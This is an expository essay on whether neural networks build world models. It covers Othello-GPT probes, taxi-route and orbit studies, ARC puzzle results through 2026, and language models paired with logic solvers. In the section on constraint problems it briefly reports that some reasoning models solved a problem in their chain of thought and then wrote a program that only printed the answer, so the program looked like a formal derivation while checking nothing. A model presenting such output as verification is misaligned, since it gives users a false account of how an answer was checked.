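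The octopus handles small talk well. When A sends instructions for building a coconut catapult, the octopus can't follow them, because it doesn't know what "coconut" and "rope" refer to. It replies "Cool idea, great job!", as B often did to similar messages. But when a bear chases A, who has only some sticks and asks how to make a weapon, the octopus can't help.

Bender and Koller put the bear question to GPT-2, which answered, "You're not going to get away with this!" Current chatbots do much better, and they are trained on far more than two islanders' small talk. Bender and Koller had rejected the objection that enough text might be enough, arguing that people constantly have new things to say, so the octopus would have to memorise infinitely many pairs of messages and replies. But their argument assumes that memorising is the only alternative to grasping meaning, and a network that generalises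 doesn't need to memorise every pair.

The argument is also narrower than people often think. Bender and Koller say that a system trained only on the text of Java programs, with no record of what the programs do, could not work out how to run one. Colleagues objected that published code includes unit tests, which pair inputs with correct outputs. Bender and Koller accepted that a learner could get partial access to meaning from these tests if people had equipped it to interpret them. Developers now train reasoning models on the results of running code, and many models also learn from images, so the strict form of the argument does not cover these models.

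Piantadosi and Hill (2022), in *Meaning without reference in large language models*, reject the first premise. They argue for conceptual role theory, on which a word's meaning lies mostly in its relations to other concepts. "Justice" has no object to point to, and people can reason about the King of San Francisco although there isn't one. A postage stamp could be microscopic, larger than a house or entirely online, so the term does not get its meaning from the stamps people have seen. Something counts as a stamp roughly because someone pays for it and attaches it to a letter so that the letter gets delivered. On this view, the octopus lacks one part of the meaning of "coconut", what a coconut looks like, much as people who had never heard of H₂O lacked part of the meaning of "water".

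Piantadosi and Hill think a model can learn such relations from text because human concepts produced the text. They compare this to working out a theory of gravity from the moon's movements, which gravity causes. Newton did this, so the comparison shows that such learning is possible, but it doesn't show that a network trained on prediction will do it.

The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes two further replies. Mandelkern and Linzen suggest that a model may inherit reference from the community whose text it learned from, just as people can refer to the Andromeda galaxy without any contact with it. Pavlick holds that researchers should settle the question by examining the models' internals. In a 2022 poll, about half of the language researchers polled said that learning only from text could give a model some real understanding of language.

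### Symbols with suggestive names

Symbolic systems have the same problem. Stevan Harnad named it the symbol grounding problem in 1990 and compared it to learning Chinese from a Chinese dictionary. Every definition consists of more Chinese words, so someone who starts with none of them would never learn what any of them mean. Similarly, a symbolic system can derive HasBorders(Andorra) from Country(Andorra), but neither expression connects the symbol "Andorra" to the actual country.

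McDermott (1976), in *Artificial intelligence meets natural stupidity*, complained that AI researchers gave parts of their programs names like UNDERSTAND and then believed the names. In a passage that *wishful mnemonics* (2023) quotes, he advises a researcher to call the main loop of such a program G0034 instead and see whether anyone is still convinced that it understands. *Truly Part of You* gives another of his examples, in which a program records that happiness is a state of mind as IS-A(HAPPINESS, STATE-OF-MIND). Renaming STATE-OF-MIND to G1073 gives IS-A(HAPPINESS, G1073), which looks much less like knowledge, although the program runs exactly as before.

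Kambhampati later used renaming to test what language models could do, whereas McDermott's version tests the programmer by removing whatever understanding the reader was supplying. A rule base with more rules about G1073 would pass more easily, since the relations would narrow down what G1073 could be. This is close to Piantadosi and Hill's theory of meaning, which can apply to both symbolic systems and networks. A lack of grounding is therefore no reason to prefer either kind of system. Reliability depends on whether a system has the right relations, which researchers can test.

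### A board that the network never saw

In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8-by-8 board. Each move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a straight line between the new disc and another of the player's own, and the trapped discs then change colour. A player has to know the current colours of the discs to know which moves are legal, and a disc may change colour many times.

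In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small transformer, Othello-GPT, on 20 million Othello games made up of random legal moves. Each game was a list of squares, such as "C5, D6". The researchers gave the network no rules, colours or board, and its only task was to predict the next move. It chose an illegal move only 0.01% of the time. When the researchers trained it without any games that opened with C5 and tested it on games that did, the error rate was only 0.02%, so it had not simply memorised the games.

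Li and colleagues used probes to test whether the network represented the board. A probe is a small, separate classifier trained to predict some fact from a network's internal vectors. After any list of moves, Othello-GPT has a vector of 512 numbers at each layer, and the researchers can replay the moves to get the actual board position. They trained probes to predict from the vector whether each square was empty, black or white, and tested them on new games. The best probe had an error rate of 1.7%.

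A probe's accuracy can be misleading, because the probe might compute the board state itself from traces of the moves. The researchers therefore also trained probes on a network with random weights, and those probes got about 26% of squares wrong. Most of the information about the board must have come from what Othello-GPT had learned.

Even an accurate probe shows only that the information is present. To test whether the network used it, Li and colleagues adjusted the vectors until the probe's output showed that one disc had changed colour, then let the network finish its prediction. The predictions fit the edited board, as they should if the network relied on this representation, although the list of moves was the same. Measured against the legal moves on the edited board, the predictions contained an average of 0.12 errors per position, compared with 2.68 without the edit. The method also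 worked for boards that no legal game could produce.

Those probes needed an extra layer because simpler linear probes, which only take weighted sums of the 512 numbers, got at least 20% of the squares wrong. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that the linear probes did badly because they classified discs as black or white. The network stores whether a disc is "mine" or "yours" from the point of view of the player whose turn it is, so black is "mine" only on every other turn. Linear probes for "mine", "yours" and "empty" were up to 99.6% accurate. The researchers could also turn one of the opponent's discs into the player's own in the network's representation simply by adding a fixed vector for "mine" on that square.

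Othello-GPT is therefore evidence against Bender and Koller's third premise, at least for a simple world. The network was trained only on expressions, yet it recovered a board that was not in its training data. It learned how the squares relate to each other, which is the part of meaning that Piantadosi and Hill thought text could supply. It did not recover reference, because the lists contained no information about whether A1 is a top or bottom corner, or about the usual green color of Othello boards.

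### One board or many local rules

A program with an explicit board would update it after every move and then look for legal moves. Othello-GPT can't update a board one move at a time, because a game has up to 60 moves and the network has eight layers. Nanda and colleagues also found that from about the middle of the game, the network sometimes computed the right legal moves in an earlier layer than the one where it got the whole board right. Late in a game, most empty squares are legal moves, so the network may be able to predict them without first working out the whole board.

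*OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics*, a 2024 interim report posted on the forum LessWrong, examined how the network works out the state of the board. One rule it appeared to use was roughly that if someone has played A4, and B4 and C4 are occupied, then B4, C4 and D4 probably belong to the opponent. This is wrong when B4 or C4 is the player's own disc, and later layers have to correct the error. Some neurons responded mainly to how far the game had progressed, which helps predict legal moves because corners are rarely legal early on. Others detected specific lines of discs that make a particular move legal. The report tentatively concluded that the network uses many independent local rules rather than a single short algorithm, though it could not rule one out.

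A reader of the report objected that this distinction may not mean much. An ordinary program for finding legal moves also runs a long series of local checks, and if they all ran at once, as they do in a transformer, an observer might take them for unrelated rules. The objection is a good one for legal-move checks, but weaker for rules that are often wrong and need correcting. The most plausible reading is that Othello-GPT does represent the board, because editing that representation changes its moves, but computes it with a patchwork of methods, like those Claude 3.5 Haiku uses for addition. Such a patchwork can be very accurate on ordinary games and still fail on a rare position that none of its rules fits.

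### Two routes to the same corner

Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, point out that predicting legal next moves is weak evidence of a world model. Their test comes from the theory of finite automata, machines with a limited number of states and fixed rules for moving between them.

In a small example game, two players drop disks into two columns, each with room for three, and the state is the number of disks in each column. After the moves 1, 1 or 2, 2, the next player may choose either column. The two states differ, though, because column 1 has room for two more disks only after 2, 2. Looking one move ahead cannot show whether a network distinguishes these states, but looking two moves ahead can. By contrast, the moves 1, 2 and 2, 1 lead to the same state, so the same continuations should be legal after both.

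The Myhill–Nerode theorem implies that for any two distinct states, some continuation is legal from one and not the other. In a large version of the game, that continuation may be very long. With seven columns and room for 1,000 disks in each, a program that picks columns at random makes a legal move in more than 99% of states, although it has no information about the board. Vafa and colleagues therefore test whether a network allows the same continuations after two sequences that lead to the same state, and whether it finds the continuations that are legal from one state but not another.

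They applied the test to transformers trained on turn-by-turn directions for taxi trips in Manhattan. Each training example gave a start, a destination and a list of compass directions. One network learned from shortest routes, a second from shortest routes on maps with distances altered to imitate traffic, and a third from random walks through the streets. To test the networks' flexibility, the researchers also replaced some of the networks' chosen turns with random legal ones, as if the driver had met a detour.

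| Training routes | Legal next turns | Same-state score | Different-state score | Valid routes, no detours | Detour at 1% of turns | Detour at 10% | Detour at 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 100% | 0.10 | 0.20 | 99% | 69% | 8% | 0% |
| Shortest, with traffic | 100% | 0.05 | 0.24 | 96% | 52% | 3% | 0% |
| Random walks | 100% | 0.50 | 1.00 | 99% | 99% | 100% | 97% |

(A perfect map would score 1 on both tests. The percentages of legal turns are rounded.)

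The first network did very well by the usual standards. It found a shortest route for 97% of new trips, and a probe could read the taxi's current location from the network's vectors 91% of the time. But the network usually treated two ways of reaching the same corner as if they led to different places. With detours at 1% of turns, 69% of its routes were valid. Its training routes averaged about 40 tokens, so roughly two-thirds of routes would meet no detour, and it seems that the network rarely recovered from even one.

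The researchers also reconstructed the street map implied by the random-walk network's routes. It contained streets that ran in impossible directions and others that would have to pass over neighbouring streets. To test whether occasional slips could explain this, they added errors to correct routes at the network's own error rate. The resulting map was much closer to Manhattan, so slips could not explain the network's strange map, although slips in a sound procedure could explain a collapse in the Tower of Hanoi.

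Still, the same network coped with detours very well, so a network whose map contains impossible streets will not necessarily fail. The training data seems to matter most. Random walks take a driver down streets that no sensible route would use. Training data made a similar difference in Othello, where a network trained on random games did well on both tests and handled detours almost perfectly. One trained on championship games failed both tests and broke down as soon as the researchers introduced detours. Strong players avoid most legal moves, so their games contain little information about what happens after those moves.

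### Accurate orbits without Newton's law

Johannes Kepler could predict where planets would go because he had found that their orbits are ellipses. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses with a law of gravity that applies to much else:

F = G m₁m₂ / r²

Here F is the force between two bodies, m₁ and m₂ are their masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a transformer that learns to predict orbits also learns this law. Piantadosi and Hill had used almost exactly this feat as a comparison.

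The network learned from ten million simulated solar systems, and its predictions for new ones were nearly perfect. The researchers then trained it a little further to predict forces instead of positions. If it had been using Newton's law all along, a few examples should have been enough. Its forces were poor. When a program searched for the formula that best described them, it found a different one for each of five sets of solar systems, including

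F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 m₁))

which does not even mention distance. The same procedure recovered the correct law when the researchers replaced the network with a simple model that received the true masses, positions and velocities.

The study also tested whether networks that had learned Othello would use the board when learning a new task that depended on it. The transformer did no better than one that started from random weights. When trained further to output the board, some networks produced boards with wrong squares but the right set of legal moves, as if they had kept only the information needed to determine those moves. This doesn't contradict the editing experiments, because a network can rely on a representation for one task without using it in another.

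Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, blame the setup of the orbit experiment. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins, each a separate token. Neighbouring bins began with unrelated vectors, and the network never fully learned which bins were close together. Without accurate distances, it could hardly learn a law about distance. Liu and colleagues used continuous coordinates and added noise during training so that their network learned to correct small errors. When it received the last 100 positions, its vectors encoded the dimensions of the ellipse almost perfectly. When it received only the last two, they encoded the force almost perfectly instead.

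So a transformer can compute Newton's force, but this one did so only after people removed the easier alternative. The version that fitted ellipses also made better predictions, and training on next positions did not favor a law that would be useful elsewhere. Restricting the network to two positions relied on human knowledge that Newton's equation needs only a planet's position and velocity. This modestly supports building knowledge in, though the researchers did not have to supply the law. Their test was also easier in that the sun's pull followed the same formula with the same strength in every system, so the network never had to learn how force depends on mass.

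### A map that someone drew

A conventional Othello program stores the state of all 64 squares and updates it by the rules after each move. A programmer can read the board directly, without a probe, and the program makes no illegal moves unless the code has a bug. A navigation program stores intersections and streets explicitly too. If a street closes, someone deletes one entry and the program searches again, so finding a detour is no harder than planning any other trip.

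Vafa and colleagues had such a map of Manhattan, which they used to generate the training routes and check the networks' answers. Where an explicit map exists, it is much better than a trained network, because it works for every trip and an error can be traced to a particular street. But if the map's author leaves out a one-way sign, the program will send drivers the wrong way down that street. Nobody has built a comparable explicit model for most of the subjects people write about.

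### From small networks to large language models

The missing map also makes general-purpose models harder to test, since researchers can only check a world model that they can specify. Vafa, Chen and colleagues specified one for seating puzzles with three people and three seats. GPT-4 solved every puzzle that had a single solution. But when two different sets of clues left the same arrangements possible, it often gave different answers about which further clues were allowed, and its same-state score was only 0.21. None of the eight language models tested scored above 0.53. This is direct evidence that a language model can give good answers despite having an inconsistent model of a tiny world, but the language models tested date from 2024 or earlier.

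Yuan and Søgaard (2025) report a more favourable result in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*. They trained seven language models on Othello, including versions of LLaMA-2, Mistral and Qwen2.5, and concluded that all of them learned the layout of the board. The models also represented it in similar ways, so the original finding was not peculiar to one small network. However, the researchers trained the models on the game itself, so the result does not show what a model learns about a world from ordinary text alone.

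For more recent models, the evidence is mostly behavioural. GPT-5's longest lift plan would be hard to explain if the model could not track where the lift and its passengers were. However, the planning files stated the rules, so the model did not have to discover them. Studies of attention heads that handle abstract variables show that large models have some of the mechanisms needed to model a world, but not whether their representation of any particular subject is coherent.

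The small networks are a better guide to what can go wrong in a large language model than to how often it does. Most text resembles championship games and sensible taxi routes more than random walks, because people write about what usually happens and what they meant to do. A model may therefore have a poor grasp of what follows an unusual step, even in a subject where its ordinary answers are excellent. The taxi networks, however, learned only from compass directions. A large language model has also learned from street names, descriptions of journeys and explanations of what a map is, and these constrain each other. Newton's law appears many times in its training text, so it only has to apply the law in the right places, not rediscover it from orbits.

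A reasoning model can also track the situation in its written reasoning instead of only in its vectors. A person or a verifier can then check each written position against the rules, if someone has written the rules down.

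## Finding a new rule from a few examples: the ARC puzzles

Othello-GPT trained on 20 million games that all followed the same rules. In the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), every puzzle has its own rule, and the solver sees only a few examples of it. The AI researcher François Chollet published ARC in 2019 and suggested tackling it with program search, a symbolic method. Program search led at first, but systems built on neural networks later overtook it. A leading 2026 language model plays the newest puzzles by writing down their rules in its own shorthand.

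### A rule in two examples

In this small puzzle, B is a blue square, R is a red one, a dot is an empty one, and a slash starts a new row:

| | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Example 1 | · B · / B · · / · · · | · R · / · · R / · · · |
| Example 2 | B · · / B B · / · · · | · · R / · R R / · · · |
| Test | B B · / · · · / · · B | ? |

In Example 1, the shape might have been mirrored from left to right or turned a quarter clockwise, since both give the same result. Example 2 rules out the turn, which would have given · R R / · R · / · · · instead of the output shown. The rule is therefore to mirror the grid and change blue to red, and the answer is · R R / · · · / R · ·.

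Real puzzles are larger and have more varied rules. In *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* (2026), Case and Danger explain that each puzzle comes with two to six examples and that no two puzzles share a rule. The rules use only concepts that nearly everyone has, such as movement, counting and sameness. Most people can solve most of the puzzles, and the median attempt takes 2.3 minutes.

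Chollet designed ARC around a definition of intelligence. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), he defines it as the efficiency with which a system turns experience and prior knowledge into skill at tasks it has not met before. Leaving out the averaging over tasks, his formula has this at its core:

generalisation difficulty / (priors + experience)

Priors are what the system knows at the start, experience is what it has learned from since, and generalisation difficulty is how far the task goes beyond both. If one chess player reaches a certain rating after a hundred games and another needs a million, they are equally skilled, but the first is more intelligent by this definition. A program that looks up every answer in a table is highly skilled but has no intelligence. Chollet therefore wanted test puzzles that neither the system nor its developers had seen. Stored patterns can supply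 the parts of a new rule, such as mirroring, but the solver still has to find the right combination.

### Searching through programs

The symbolic method starts with a small programming language for grids, with operations such as "mirror", "rotate", "crop" and "recolour". A computer tries every one-step program on the examples, then every two-step program, and so on. In the puzzle above, no single step works, but "mirror, then recolour blue as red" reproduces both outputs.

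Fitting the examples is not enough. Consider the rule "mirror and recolour, but return an empty grid if the bottom-right square is blue". It also fits both examples, where that square is empty, but gives the wrong answer on the test. Program search usually deals with this by preferring short programs. One version chooses the program p that minimises

L(p) + L(examples | p)

where the first term is the length of the program and the second is the length of the corrections needed to turn its outputs into the right ones. The rule about the corner needs no corrections, but it is longer, so it loses.

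The difficulty is the number of candidates. With 100 operations to choose from at each step, a program of k steps can take 100ᵏ forms:

| Steps | Programs | Time at a million programs per second |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10,000 | 0.01 seconds |
| 3 | 1 million | 1 second |
| 5 | 10 billion | nearly 3 hours |
| 6 | 1 trillion | 12 days |
| 8 | 10 quadrillion | 317 years |

A better language can greatly reduce the number of programs to try. Suppose its designer adds 100 operations that each replace two old steps. A six-step program might then need only three steps, and there are 8 million three-step programs. But the designer has to guess which operations unseen puzzles will need, so much of the knowledge in such a system comes from a person.

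Johan Sokrates Wind won the first ARC contest, in 2020, with a search of this kind that solved about 20% of the hidden puzzles. Better search does not make up for a poor choice of operations. *Neurosymbolic Program Synthesis for the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus* describes a solver that uses learned guesses to guide its search and outperforms brute force by a factor of 235, but it solved only 3.5% of the evaluation puzzles in the original ARC, now called ARC-AGI-1.

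### Networks that train during the test

In test-time training, a program adjusts a network's weights again for each puzzle. For the small puzzle above, it might hide the output of Example 2 and train the network to predict it from Example 1, then do the reverse. It can make more training data by rotating the whole puzzle or swapping its colours throughout. The network then predicts the test output directly, without producing an explicit rule.

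*ARC-AGI-2*, a 2025 paper by Chollet and colleagues, credits such methods with much of the progress in the 2024 contest. A team called the ARChitects won it with 53.5% on ARC-AGI-1. These networks often have built-in knowledge too. For example, in *ARC-AGI-2 Technical Report*, Lemes de Oliveira, Bobokhonov and colleagues (2026) combine training at test time with assumptions about the structure of grids and a special code of only 125 tokens.

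A network can solve many ARC puzzles without any earlier training. Vakde's *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents* describes a small transformer trained from scratch for an hour and a half on one graphics card. It had no built-in language of grid operations and had never been trained on text. It learned from the solved training puzzles and from the examples in the evaluation puzzles, whose answers stayed hidden. It solved 44% of the public ARC-AGI-1 evaluation puzzles, but only 7% on ARC-AGI-2, the harder version.

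A second neural method still searches for a program, but a language model reads the examples and writes the candidates in Python. The computer runs each one to see whether it reproduces the outputs. The model's training steers it towards plausible programs, so it can find a long one without trying all the shorter ones first. On ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard*, two systems of this type, by Ryan Greenblatt and Jeremy Berman, scored 43.0% and 53.6% on ARC-AGI-1.

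Reasoning models can also work entirely in their chain of thought, where they propose a rule, try it on the examples and revise it. In that case, no outside program checks whether the rule fits.

### From o3 to GPT-6.2 Astra

In October 2024, Knoop and Chollet wrote in *How to Beat ARC-AGI by Combining Deep Learning and Program Synthesis* that deep learning was not enough to beat their contest. Two months later, a preview of OpenAI's reasoning model o3 scored 75.7% on ARC-AGI-1, at an estimated $200 per puzzle, and 87.5% with 172 times as much computing.

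ARC Prize, the foundation that Chollet and Mike Knoop set up to run the contests, released ARC-AGI-2 in March 2025. Its designers removed puzzles that brute-force search could solve and usually combined two or more rules in one puzzle. The o3 preview scored an estimated 4% on ARC-AGI-2. By December 2025, ARC Prize was reporting scores above 50%, and a year later four contest teams had passed 85%, as Faisal reports in *ARC Prize 2026* (2026).

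The scores in the table come from different sets of puzzles. Anyone can read the public set. ARC Prize uses the semi-private set to test commercial models and keeps the private set for contest entries, which run offline on limited hardware. ARC Prize's *Leaderboard* gives the contest budget as $50 for 120 puzzles, or about 42 cents each.

| Date | Version and set | System | Score | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
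| Dec 2024 | 1, semi-private | o3 preview | 75.7% | about $200 per puzzle |
| Nov 2025 | 2, private | NVARC, the contest winner | 24.03% | $0.20 per puzzle |
| Dec 2025 | 2, semi-private | Claude Opus 4.5 | 37.6% | $2.20 per puzzle |
| Dec 2025 | 2, semi-private | Poetiq, which has a model refine its answers | 54% | $30 per puzzle |
| Dec 2026 | 2, private | Fields Model, the contest winner | 91.25% | within contest limits |
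| Mar 2026 | 3, semi-private | Best model at launch | 0.51% | |
| Jul 2026 | 3, semi-private | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.78% | |
| Sep 2026 | 3, semi-private | GPT-6 Astra, own notes only | 62.7% | $26,098 in total |
| Sep 2026 | 3, semi-private | GPT-6 Astra, reasoning kept | 99.9% | $18,817 in total |
| Dec 2026 | 3 | Claude Fable 5.2, own notes only | 81.2% | |
| Dec 2026 | 3 | GPT-6.2 Astra, own notes only | 70.3% | |
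| Dec 2026 | 3 | GPT-6.2 Astra, reasoning kept | 100% | |

ARC-AGI-3, from March 2026, replaces the puzzles with small games. A player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured squares and a list of legal actions, but gets no rules or stated goal (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026, *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*). The score depends on how many actions a system takes compared with people playing for the first time. To score 100%, it has to finish every level in no more actions than the human baseline.

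The two rows for GPT-6 Astra differ in what information the model retained between moves. In ARC Prize's standard set-up, it carries forward only the notes it selects, while in the other, its earlier reasoning stays available. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had already reported a similar effect for GPT-5.6 Sol. Some of the early failures therefore came from losing earlier work rather than from an inability to find the rules. The same distinction between missing knowledge and missing capacity made the Tower of Hanoi results hard to interpret.

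### AlexNot, a solver without a neural network

Case and Danger built AlexNot to test how well a purely symbolic system could solve the puzzles. It searches for the programs that best compress the examples, much as in the formula above. Its evolutionary search keeps a varied group of candidate programs, changes them at random and retains the better ones. Pattern-matchers for basic concepts direct the search towards promising changes. People can read every step of the result, and AlexNot also gives a range of possible answers and estimates how likely each one is.

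AlexNot scored 13.33% on the public evaluation set of ARC-AGI-2. Each puzzle took 30 seconds of processor time and cost $0.000035, over 5,000 times cheaper than NVARC. Case and Danger compare the score with those of the top three teams in the 2025 contest, but those teams were tested on private puzzles, while AlexNot's developers could see the public ones. A fairer comparison is with Claude Opus 4.6, which scored 85.28% on the public set when it could write and run code, according to Symbolica's *SotA ARC-AGI-2 Results with REPL Agents* (2026).

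AlexNot and NVARC together scored 31.53% on the contest's Kaggle leaderboard. NVARC's winning score was 24.03%, but that comes from the final ranking, which uses different hidden puzzles, so the gap of 7.5 points is only a rough measure of what AlexNot added. Case and Danger take the result to show that neural and symbolic methods work better together than apart. The result does suggest that AlexNot solves some puzzles that NVARC misses. But combining any two systems with different weaknesses tends to help, so a second neural network might have added as much.

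AlexNot also depends on the pattern-matchers, which its developers chose by hand. This is fair under Chollet's rules, since ARC assumes that everyone taking the test shares some basic concepts. Choosing by hand works because ARC needs so few concepts, whereas the Cyc team spent decades trying to write down the ones behind everyday life. But Case and Danger built a second version that finds differential equations from noisy measurements, so the method is not confined to grids. They say they don't want the field to return to purely symbolic AI.

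### Symbols, efficiency or practice with grids

Results on ARC no longer support the design claim, that engineers must build symbols into a system. Vakde's network solved 44% of the ARC-AGI-1 puzzles without a grid language, and reasoning models scored much higher. According to ARC Prize, Tufa Labs found that hand-crafted tools hurt the score of its prize-winning ARC-AGI-3 entry, as Sutton would have predicted.

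The evidence that good solvers end up using symbols is stronger. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes how the model turned unfamiliar games into compact sets of logical rules and invented a shorthand for tracking the state of play and planning its actions. Zeng and colleagues' system requires a language model to write each game's rules as a program, test the program against what has happened so far and use it to plan. The system scored about 99% on the public games, although it reran games on which it had scored poorly with a stronger model and kept the better score. In Symbolica's tests, running code also raised ARC-AGI-2 scores by 10 points for GPT-5.2 and 20 points for Claude Opus 4.5. Explicit rules help, and models now write them unprompted, but none of this proves that they are necessary. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey of ARC systems, goes too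 far when it concludes from the best systems' designs that high performance requires representations built from reusable parts.

Efficiency on the ARC puzzles can be measured by actions or by cost. GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels, but the survey found systems with similar accuracy whose costs differed by a factor of more than a thousand. Neither measure quite matches Chollet's definition of intelligence, which divides by prior knowledge and experience, because both leave out what a model learned before the test. If the training text of a large language model counts as experience, GPT-6 Astra has had vastly more of it than any human player, and by this definition it could be less intelligent than human players despite its higher score.

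Some of that experience probably included ARC itself. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), a report that Chollet co-wrote, concludes that reasoning models' performance still depends on what their training covered. It cites Gemini 3 Deep Think, which called 3 green and 6 magenta, as ARC does, although the prompt contained only numbers and did not mention ARC. The model had therefore seen the format before, though this does not mean that it remembered answers to hidden puzzles. *PotARCin* (2026) proposes checking whether a model that solves an ARC-AGI-1 puzzle can use the same rule in closely related tasks, as someone who had really learned it should.

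Chollet's 2024 forecast is hard to judge because he and his colleagues describe the winning methods so broadly. *ARC-AGI-2* treats writing a chain of thought as a form of search at test time, alongside symbolic program search. The o3 results, which came within two months of the forecast, confirmed it if a chain of thought counts as the missing ingredient, but refuted it if a chain of thought counts as deep learning. Chollet's best-known criticism of language models, that OpenAI had set back progress towards general intelligence by five to ten years, is also from 2024. TechRadar republished it in October 2026 as a "quote of the day", but it predates all the scores in the table.

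His definition has changed less than the test. In September 2026, ARC Prize defined artificial general intelligence as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, just as efficiently, and described its puzzles as a way to measure the remaining gap. Faisal reports that, with ARC-AGI-2 largely solved, the foundation plans to release ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027. It will test whether systems can come up with new ideas instead of applying known ones.

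## Language models that use symbolic tools: logic solvers and coding agents

Some systems that solve ARC puzzles have a language model write a program, which an ordinary computer then runs. People use the same division of labour for logic puzzles, scheduling and planning. The model translates a problem from English into a formal language, a solver derives the answer, and the model translates the answer back. Early language models improved greatly with this method. The best current ones often gain less, because they can do much of the reasoning themselves. Researchers also disagree about what deserves the credit when a model succeeds with tools. They disagree most openly about Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent.

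### Three people in three seats

Ana, Ben and Cal sit in a row of three seats, numbered 1 to 3 from left to right. Ben sits in the seat just to the right of Ana's. Ana sits in seat 1 only if Ben sits in seat 3. Where does everyone sit?

A model can call the three seat numbers A, B and C and write the puzzle as constraints:

- A, B and C are different numbers from 1 to 3
- B = A + 1
- A = 1 → B = 3

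The solver uses only these lines. If A were 3, B would be 4, but there is no seat 4. If A were 1, B would have to be both 2 and 3, which is impossible. So A is 2, B is 3 and C is 1, and the model outputs the order Cal, Ana, Ben.

Now suppose the model misreads "only if" as "if" and writes B = 3 → A = 1. A still can't be 3. If A were 2, B would be 3, and then A would have to be 1, a contradiction. So A is 1, B is 2 and C is 3. Everybody is in the wrong seat, although every step of the derivation is valid. The solver never receives the English text, so it can't detect the mistake, just as applying a sound rule could not reveal that Iceland has no land border. Some mistakes are easier to catch. If the model had put Ben just to the left of Ana, the solver would have found two solutions, a sign of an error because the puzzle should have only one.

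### A shrinking advantage

The best-known early systems of this kind, Logic-LM and LINC, date from 2023. Logic-LM returns the solver's feedback to the model, which then revises its translation, while LINC hands the deduction to a theorem prover and takes a majority vote to reduce the effect of translation mistakes (Wang, Seggoju and Paschke, 2026, *Empirical Analysis of Chain-of-Thought and Solver-Augmented Large Language Models for Deductive Reasoning*).

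With GPT-4, Logic-LM scored about 12 percentage points higher than chain of thought on two standard tests, ProofWriter and LogicalDeduction. ProofWriter lists facts and rules in plain English, and the model must decide whether a statement is true, false or undetermined. LogicalDeduction consists of puzzles like the one about the seats.

Wang and colleagues repeated the comparison with GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1. Each model had one attempt, either reasoning in words or writing a translation for the solver. On ProofWriter, the solver added 2.2 points to Gemini's score but only 0.06 to GPT-5's. On LogicalDeduction, it slightly lowered every model's score. Averaged over three tests, the solver's effect on a model's score ranged from a loss of 0.25 points to a gain of 0.63. Every score was above 96%, so these tests are now too easy to show a difference between the two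 methods.

The researchers therefore generated problems that need up to 17 steps of inference. Up to five steps, the methods did about equally well. The solver then led by 5 points at 6–9 steps, 8 points at 10–13 and 14 points at 14–17. Accuracy with the solver still fell to about 77% of its level on the shortest problems, compared with 62% for chain of thought. The solver's logic remained sound, but longer problems gave the model more chances to mistranslate, for example by using different symbols for the same property.

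The true gap may be larger, because Wang and colleagues discarded every problem where a language model's direct answer disagreed with the solver's. They did this to remove badly worded problems, but it probably also removed some good problems that are hard for models to solve unaided.

A solver can also make up for a model's smaller size. On the standard tests, open models with 14 to 32 billion weights, such as Qwen3-32B, came close to GPT-5 when all of them translated the problems for a solver. Two small versions of DeepSeek-R1 failed completely because they kept working on the problems in English instead of translating them.

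### When translation costs more than it gains

*When Do Symbolic Solvers Enhance Reasoning in Large Language Models?* (NeurIPS 2025) concludes that a solver helps only when a problem requires little implicit reasoning but has many combinations to try. GPT-4o did better on short deductions without a solver. A solver helped significantly with constraint problems, which require repeatedly undoing earlier choices. In Zebra puzzles, for instance, clues about neighbours, pets and drinks determine who lives in which house. Given a solver and an example of how to write constraints, the much weaker CodeLlama-13B beat GPT-4o on difficult Zebra puzzles.

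Newer models gave a less favourable result. *A Reality Check of Language Models as Formalizers on Constraint Satisfaction Problems* (Amonkar, Kayan and colleagues, 2025) tested six models on 100 problems from each of four tasks: finding a free slot in people's calendars, planning a trip with direct flights, meeting friends across a city, and solving Zebra-style puzzles. The models either answered directly or wrote a program, in plain Python or for the solver Z3. If a program crashed or found no answer, the model could revise it up to five times.

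In 12 of 16 combinations of model and task, the four reasoning models (GPT-5, o3-mini, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-32B) did worse when they wrote a program than when they answered directly. Two ordinary models did worse with a program in 4 of 8 combinations.

The accuracy of programs also fell steeply as problems grew, although in theory they should cope better with large problems, because a translation grows only in proportion to the text while the number of possible answers grows exponentially. In 10 of 12 combinations, programs succeeded less than half as often on the fifth of problems with the most constraints as on the fifth with the fewest. Most wrong answers came from misstated constraints, such as a period that ended at 16:00 instead of 18:00.

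Some programs contained no constraints. The reasoning model had worked out an answer in its chain of thought and then written a program that only printed it. Such a program looks like a formal derivation, but running it does not check the answer.

The two studies are compatible. GPT-4o does not write out long reasoning before it answers, so a solver adds the backtracking it lacks. A reasoning model can backtrack in its chain of thought, so for problems of moderate size, translating them for a solver mainly adds a new source of error. The solver should do better again when the reasoning becomes too long for the model, as it did in the 17-step deductions, if the model can still translate the problem.

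### Propose, check and revise

In LLM-Modulo, the arrangement that Kambhampati favours, the language model does not translate the problem for a solver. It proposes an answer, and other programs check it. Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks*, describe a loop:

1. The model reads the problem and proposes a plan.
2. A set of critics examines the plan. Hard critics check whether it is correct, as VAL does for PDDL plans. Soft critics judge matters such as style, and may be language models themselves.
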